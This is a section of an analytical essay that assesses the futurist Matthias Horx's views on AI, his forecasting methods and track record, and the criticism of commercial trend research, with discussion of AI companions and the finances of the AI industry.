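Horx's remedy, the new Human Digital, starts from people's autonomy and ability to decide, and bases its requirements for technology on them. On the podcast, he described the alternative as digitalising everything, which society would not endure. He thought this was often just a way to save money, and that the savings then fail to appear. When the host teased Germans about their anxiety over technology, Horx defended it, saying that fear can be an instinct that something is wrong. He called AI a *Zumutung*, German for an unreasonable demand, a word he likes to read as a call to courage (*Mut*).

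The idea belongs to what Horx calls humanistic futurism. *Humanistic Futurism*, a list of principles on his website, describes technology as "important, but not everything". It holds that the future depends as much on forms of cooperation, emotions and psychological processes, and it is sceptical of both technical and apocalyptic exaggeration. This explains his impatience with technological fixes, such as companies in crisis buying computers. Horx and his wife, Oona Horx-Strathern, apply the same thinking at home. She told Pfister that their house near Vienna is "socially smart", and he dismissed bathroom mirrors that recommend vitamins as more future bullshit.

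The idea also has a market. iF Design (2024) lists "Human Digitality" among six transformations in a trend report made with Horx's think tank, The Future:Project.

Human Digital is a sensible starting point, and Stark-Watzinger did not object to it. She described "real-world laboratories", where her ministry has people try out a technology so that researchers can study its social effects as well as its technical ones. But Human Digital leaves the hard decisions open. Some old people would rather be washed by a machine than by a stranger, for example, and respecting their autonomy would then favour the robot that Horx dislikes. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further than Horx by requiring that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems and stop them. It is probably easier to tell whether a company has met that requirement than whether it has been human.

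### Why Horx expects a correction

Horx is less gloomy about AI than his complaints suggest, because he expects people to push back. He told the Augsburger Allgemeine in December 2024 that every one-sided development produces a counter-impulse, and he called this a dialectic of the world that people can trust. In his view, constant screen use eventually exhausts people, so they begin to value what screens displaced, and books and even paper return. This idea of a counter-impulse was already the second rule in his *15½ Regeln für die Zukunft*, and the third was that the old always comes back and renews itself in the process. He made a similar point earlier in TÜV Nord's *Steckbrief Matthias Horx* (2017), where he said that societies correct technologies to a human scale after a pioneering phase.

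In January 2025, Horx forecast that AI will lead people back to their humanity because they will learn how to handle it, which follows from applying the rule to AI. On the podcast, he had predicted a kind of resistance if companies added AI to everything they could, and he said that would sort itself out.

His examples show a good instinct, but he was careless with the facts. Printed books have indeed survived, and e-books make up only about 6% of consumer book sales in Germany. He expected bans on smartphones for under-15s to spread from Scandinavia, but restrictions on social media have spread instead. Denmark's main parties agreed on an age limit of 15 in November 2025, and Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on the big platforms since December 2025. In January 2025 he cited Ireland as introducing a minimum age for smartphones, but it had only voluntary agreements among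 parents. He also said then that the number of social media users was already falling. It was rising, to more than five and a half billion accounts by late 2025, but people were spending less time on them. In *Have we passed peak social media?* (October 2025), John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times reported that daily use in rich countries had peaked in 2022 and dropped by almost a tenth by the end of 2024.

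AI companions are a harder test of Horx's view because they offer a substitute for human companionship, which he thinks people won't give up. In November 2026, 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Since about 7% had none, at least three-quarters of those who had used AI as a companion must also have had such a friendship.

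This supports Horx's thesis that most people don't want to do without other people. It gives less support to his prediction of resistance, since a habit shared by a third of the young looks more like adoption. Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. The survey can't show whether the chatbots made them lonely or lonely people sought out chatbots, and either would be consistent with Horx's rule. Horx and his family discussed AI relationships on their podcast in December 2025, and their yearbook *Beyond* includes a type of future person called the "Robo-Lonely", according to the episode notes on Audible (2026).

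### Money and the AI bubble

On 5 March 2026 the family devoted an episode to AI "at the tipping point". According to the notes on Audible, it covers language models flooding the internet, the commitment and closeness of human speech, and whether and how the AI bubble will burst. Horx had already given his explanation of the bubble in January 2025, when he said that economic interests steer the euphoria about AI to an extreme degree.

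In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) examined how that euphoria arose. He read the websites of six chatbots, public statements by prominent technology figures, and 86 New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024. Companies presented chatbots as if they knew things, beginning with OpenAI's invitation to "ask me anything". Journalists then wrote about eerie conversations and a battle between technology giants, and by spring 2023 both companies and journalists were talking of salvation or extinction. Bareis argues that people who start a hype exploit uncertainty about the future to gain attention, followers and investment, and don't much care whether their promises are true. He draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, which makes his vocabulary very close to Horx's.

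But Bareis blames more parties than Horx does. Hype needs an audience to carry it, and the New York Times used the battle metaphor more than the chief executives did. Google's Sundar Pichai even said that the word "race" sometimes worried him. Newspapers have commercial motives too, though different from those of a company selling chatbots. Bareis also includes implausibility in his definition of hype, so his reading of texts can show how people talked up chatbots but not that the promises were false. He did not measure investment or share prices, where evidence for Horx's claim about money ought to appear.

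The Next Web (November 2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that the company took in almost three times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Revenue on that scale shows that customers find the technology useful. However, the adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, so OpenAI spent roughly two dollars for each one it earned, and it depends on investors who believe that revenue will grow much larger. Fortune (December 2026) reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* that annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, although OpenAI says that it is growing rapidly.

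Investors had begun to doubt by then. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell by 5.5% on 5 November, and an index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters (November 2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, attributed the sell-off to worries about financing and returns on AI spending, and to the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, which might slow the building of data centres. The first two worries are close to what Horx had been saying, but they concern the price of AI companies, and a share can be too expensive even when the product works. British trains, for example, kept running when railway shares collapsed after 1845.

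## How Horx forecasts, what came true and what critics say

Companies and ministries ask Horx about AI because he forecasts for a living, so his methods and track record matter.

### Holistic prognostics

In *Answers to four frequently asked questions*, Horx calls his method holistic prognostics. He thinks the future is too complex for any one discipline, so he draws on systems theory, psychology, economics, game theory, probability, evolutionary theory and philosophy. He also recommends humour, saying that only people who have it can keep two contradictory truths in mind without going mad.

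That describes an attitude more than a procedure. Kelber and Horx, in *Integrierte systemische Prognostik*, an introduction to the method from about 2012, are much more specific. They argue that a forecaster can rarely predict a single event, and should instead state the conditions under which something will happen, or how probable it is. They borrow from Thomas Bayes, the eighteenth-century English clergyman who found a way to revise a belief as evidence comes in:

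1. Write down a first assumption, which may be subjective.
2. Collect data that bear on it.
3. Leave room for causes that are still unknown.
4. Go through the known biases and remove as many as possible.
5. State a relative forecast, with a probability or as an "if, then" sentence.

In their example, someone who has watched a cat for long enough might say that when it miaows, there is an 80% chance it is hungry and a 20% chance of something else, such as boredom.

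Kelber and Horx also want forecasts to be falsifiable. They rule out bare claims that something exists, such as "there are aliens", and claims that cover every outcome, such as the German joke that when the cock crows on the dung heap, the weather will change or stay as it is.

To forecast technology, they use the model from Horx's book *Technolution*, in which human culture is the environment where inventions survive or die out. Five motives drive a technology forward: mobility, power, efficiency, control and status. Five things hold it back: habit, money already sunk in older systems, fear of losing control, ethical crises and weariness with complexity. The forecaster scores each one, then asks whether ordinary people can try the technology out, see an advantage immediately and use it without much learning.

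ChatGPT would have done well on those last questions in 2022, since it was free, ran in a browser and needed no instructions. It reached an estimated 100 million users within about two months. Horx could have used these questions to predict very fast adoption.

Kelber and Horx wrote that the model had proved more valid in practice than the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds, but they gave no count of hits and misses. They also cited the psychologist Paul Meehl, who found that simple formulas using three or four facts predicted things like reoffending better than trained specialists did. Meehl thought the specialists tried to be too clever, a criticism that could also apply to a method that combines eight bodies of theory.

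### Re-Gnose and the essay of March 2020

Horx's other technique, Re-Gnose, has little to do with calculation. The name reverses *Prognose*, the German word for forecast. His essay *The Post Corona World* (Horx, 2020) introduced it to a large public during the first coronavirus lockdowns. The book that followed, *Die Zukunft nach Corona*, has a chapter on how the essay spread online.

The exercise starts with imagining a moment when the crisis is over. In *Die Welt nach Corona*, the German version of the essay, Horx chose a pavement café in a big city in September 2020. The next step is to add detail. In his scene it is warm and people are out on the street again, and Horx asked whether they move differently and whether the wine tastes as it used to, or better. The main question is what will surprise us when we look back. The answers describe how people coped, so those who do the exercise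 return to the present with a picture of their own adaptation as well as of events. Horx compared this to a visit to the dentist, where the dread beforehand gives way to relief at having managed it.

The psychologist Gary Klein recommended something similar to managers in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). A team imagines that its project has failed and lists the reasons. The team does this to find weaknesses, whereas Horx assumes that things turned out well and looks for the way there. His approach may give people courage, but it is a poor way to predict whether things will turn out well. The Zukunftsinstitut had taken a more cautious approach with four scenarios for the pandemic, which AMS Vision-Rundschau's *Meinungen zum Leben mit und nach Corona* (2020) lists under 15 March.

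Horx subtitled the essay a "backwards Corona forecast", and several of its claims are specific enough to check, though he could say that an exercise of this kind need not come true.

Horx correctly predicted several changes in how people would use technology. Video meetings proved practical, teachers learned to teach online, and working from home became normal for many. He also expected drugs that improved survival to be found by the summer, and in June 2020 researchers in Oxford announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among Covid-19 patients on ventilators by about a third. He also suggested that Donald Trump might lose the election that November.

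Horx also wrote that artificial intelligence had been of limited help against the virus, which was largely right. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* (2021), Roberts and colleagues examined 62 studies of software that read chest scans for signs of the disease, and judged none of the models fit for use in hospitals.

But he went much further, concluding from this that the great technology hype was over and that hardly anybody still believed in digital salvation. The Nasdaq rose by about 44% that year. Two months after the essay appeared, OpenAI presented GPT-3, the language model from which ChatGPT descends. By January 2025, Horx was complaining about euphoria over AI.

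Horx was also too optimistic about the pandemic. Germany closed its restaurants again in November 2020, and far more people died of Covid-19 there that winter than in the spring.

### Forecasts with a date

The superforecasters whom Horx praised in Monocle, by contrast, attach a date and a probability to each forecast so that others can score it. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25.

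Horx said in 2023 that Trump would probably fail in 2024. "Probably" could mean a 55% chance or a 95% chance. At 55%, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.30, which is not much worse than tossing a coin. At 95%, it gets 0.90, which is a serious mistake.

| Claim | Date | Outcome | Horx's later comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet will not become a mass medium | 2001, quoted second-hand | Wrong in the ordinary sense: 39% of Germans aged 14 and over were online in 2001 and 94% in 2021 | None known |
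| Nobody will talk about Facebook in five or six years | 2010 | Wrong: about 1.9 billion monthly users at the end of 2016 | Too quick, and angry; it came true much later |
| The internet will change daily life less in the next few years than before | June 2017 | Doubtful: the share of Germans working at least partly from home roughly doubled between 2019 and 2021 | None known |
| Trump may lose the election | March 2020 | Right | None known |
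| Trump will probably fail in 2024 | 2023 | Wrong: Trump won | He will still fail, on another level |
| Global CO₂ emissions will peak within five years | January 2025 | Open until 2030 | None yet |

The oldest of these forecasts is the hardest to judge because the article around it is missing. Frank (2021), a fund manager writing for the Frankfurt stock exchange's website, repeated the sentence in a list of famous errors but did not say where Horx had published it. Horx may have meant only that the internet would never work like television, with a few stations broadcasting to everybody, which would have been a much better forecast.

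The 2017 forecast also deserves some leniency, because Horx could hardly have known that a pandemic would send people home to work. In the same interview, he told TÜV NORD that society was starting to civilise the digital "wild west", including Facebook. The European Union's data protection rules took effect in 2018, and its Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to deal with illegal content, followed in 2022.

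Other forecasts of his have also come true. Druckmarkt's *Die digitale Entgiftung* (2015) quoted him as saying that some of the many useless magazines would disappear, and in 2023 the media group RTL Deutschland announced that it would close 23 titles. In January 2025 he told Pfister that sales of electric cars would rise massively, and they kept growing worldwide that year. Neither prediction was daring. His better forecasts are mostly about how people and institutions respond to existing technology, and he has been worse at judging how far a technology will go.

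Six forecasts are too few to give a hit rate, especially since interviewers like to bring up the embarrassing ones. Zukunftsinstitut's *Erfolgreiche Prognosen von Gestern* (2010), a paper on successful forecasts of the past, argues that across the whole field people write down failed forecasts, which are entertaining, and tend to forget the ones that came true.

Horx told the Augsburger Allgemeine that futures research now deals less with dates and more with understanding "spaces of possibility". He reasonably pointed out that nobody can forecast the exact weather in a Bavarian town four weeks ahead, but scientists can model climate change rather well. Two weeks later, however, he gave Pfister a date for the peak in emissions, which makes him less convincing.

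His favourite example of a predictable future is also weaker than he thinks. He told both interviewers that a test by the American couples' therapists John and Julie Gottman predicts with 90% certainty whether a marriage will last. Heyman and Slep showed in *The Hazards of Predicting Divorce Without Crossvalidation* (2001) that such formulas look far more accurate on the couples used to build them than on new ones.

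Horx's admission about Facebook was candid, and he had a point about young people. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American teenagers using Facebook fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022. But losing teenagers is very different from being forgotten, and his claim that the forecast came true late is a runaway narrative of his own. His answer about Trump is similar, except that he changed the meaning of failure instead of the date.

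He has also announced the peak of the digital age more than once. In 2015 he thought the digital revolution had reached its zenith, according to Druckmarkt. In 2017 he said connectivity was reaching its limits, and in 2020 that the technology hype was over. Horx has had to keep postponing the disenchantment, much as people who predict household robots keep postponing their arrival. This part of his record should worry anyone who relies on him about AI.

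### The case against commercial trend research

The sociologist Holger Rust had been writing about trend research for more than a decade when he attacked the whole field in *Zukunftsillusionen* (Rust, 2008). His main charge is "strategic opportunism", meaning that researchers fit their studies to what the client needs or what will make news. In his account, a company pays for a study that finds a trend suited to its plans, then cites the trend as evidence that the plans are right. Newspapers pick up the trend's catchy English name, and the press coverage serves as proof of quality. Rust calls the result tabloid research and considers most of its findings trivial or superfluous, and quite a few of them wrong. His chapter headings name Horx's first two companies, the Trendbüro and the Zukunftsinstitut.

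Rust also noticed a contradiction in what the clients want. They know the future will surprise them, so they hire people who promise to make it predictable. He would rather managers put a well-framed question to many different people, including their own junior staff, who usually know everyday life better than the board does. This would help a company react to what is coming, though not predict it.

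Rust had his own stake in the criticism, since he wrote that he worried about the job prospects of social science students, who compete with trend researchers for clients' attention. Other academics also distance themselves from trend research. In *Aeternitas quo vadis?*, Dimbath separates social-science forecasting from popular trend research, and the Zentrum für Zukunftsstudien, an academic centre for futures studies, advertises serious work on possible futures instead of short-lived trends. Academics are partly defending their own field here, but that does not refute Rust's complaint about method.

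Müller attacked Horx personally in a 2003 profile. He wrote that customers don't want bad news, so Horx tells them everything will be fine. When a rosy future fails to arrive, according to Müller, Horx turns from a futurist back into a trend researcher and debunks what he had recently promoted. The profile is satire and includes some hearsay, but one of its examples is easy to verify. *Smart Capitalism*, which Müller describes as a hymn to the new markets, came out in 2001, as those markets were collapsing.

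Horx has replied to critics at length. In Zukunftsinstitut's *Ist die Trend- und Zukunftsforschung eine Wissenschaft?* (2010), he argued that people expect more precision from forecasters than any honest method can deliver, and that forecasting can only deal in probabilities. He also thought specialists resent anyone who works across their disciplines, and he attributed some of the hostility to envy and ideology. His point about precision is fair, but his remarks about envy, even if true, do not rebut the charge that researchers tailor their results.

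Horx's view of that charge is surprisingly close to Rust's. Zukunftsinstitut's *Prognostische Irrtümer (und ihre Gründe)* (2010), his paper on why forecasts fail, states that forecasts are for sale. It says, without giving a source, that about 75% of published forecasts serve a direct purpose, such as marketing, and adds that the desired result is often fixed before the study begins. Horx's examples include a telecoms company, a diabetes foundation and a welfare association, but none of his own clients. In Zukunftsinstitut's *Trendforschung* (2010), he also distinguished trends, which he called diagnoses, from forecasts. This distinction protects trend research from the charge of predicting badly, but it also means that being good at spotting trends doesn't prove someone is good at prediction.

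### How much of this bears on AI

Horx's prediction that AI will lead people back to their humanity is hard to test because he has not said by when this will happen or what would count as failure. Someone will always put the phone away, so a supporting example can always be found. His rule of trend and countertrend comes very close to the bare "there are" claims that he and Kelber had ruled out of serious forecasting.

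In the Zukunftsinstitut paper on successful forecasts, Horx concluded that specialism makes people blind to the future and that well-read generalists do best. In Todd's scoring of recent AI forecasts, however, the specialists were more accurate than the generalists. Horx counted a 1983 IBM study among the successes and praised it for cutting the "myth" of artificial intelligence down to size. The study had predicted that by 2010 people would treat AI as a mere tool. That was a reasonable description of 2010, but two years later a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the present boom.

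Horx also earns money from scepticism. The Bundesbank biography presents him as a futurist who doesn't chase every fear or technology hype, so scepticism is part of what his clients buy. A manager who is nervous about AI may well enjoy hearing that experienced teams remain indispensable. His financial interest is a reason to ask him for evidence, just as it is with companies that sell AI.

Horx's forecasting record matters when he offers his own judgement instead of reasons, as he mostly does when he says that a hype is about to pass. It does not refute his arguments. Whether a machine needs a body to gain power over people does not depend on what he said about Facebook, and his claim that correcting AI takes longer than doing the work oneself was worth testing no matter who made it.

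Horx also has an argument that makes any forecaster's record harder to judge. Zukunftsinstitut's *Das zweite prognostische Paradox* (2010) describes forecasts that fail because people hear them and act. A warning of famine may lead farmers to plant more, and the warning then looks foolish because the famine never comes. The same applies to the warnings about AI that Horx dismisses as horror stories. If they persuade companies and governments to take precautions and nothing terrible happens, that will not show that the danger was a myth.
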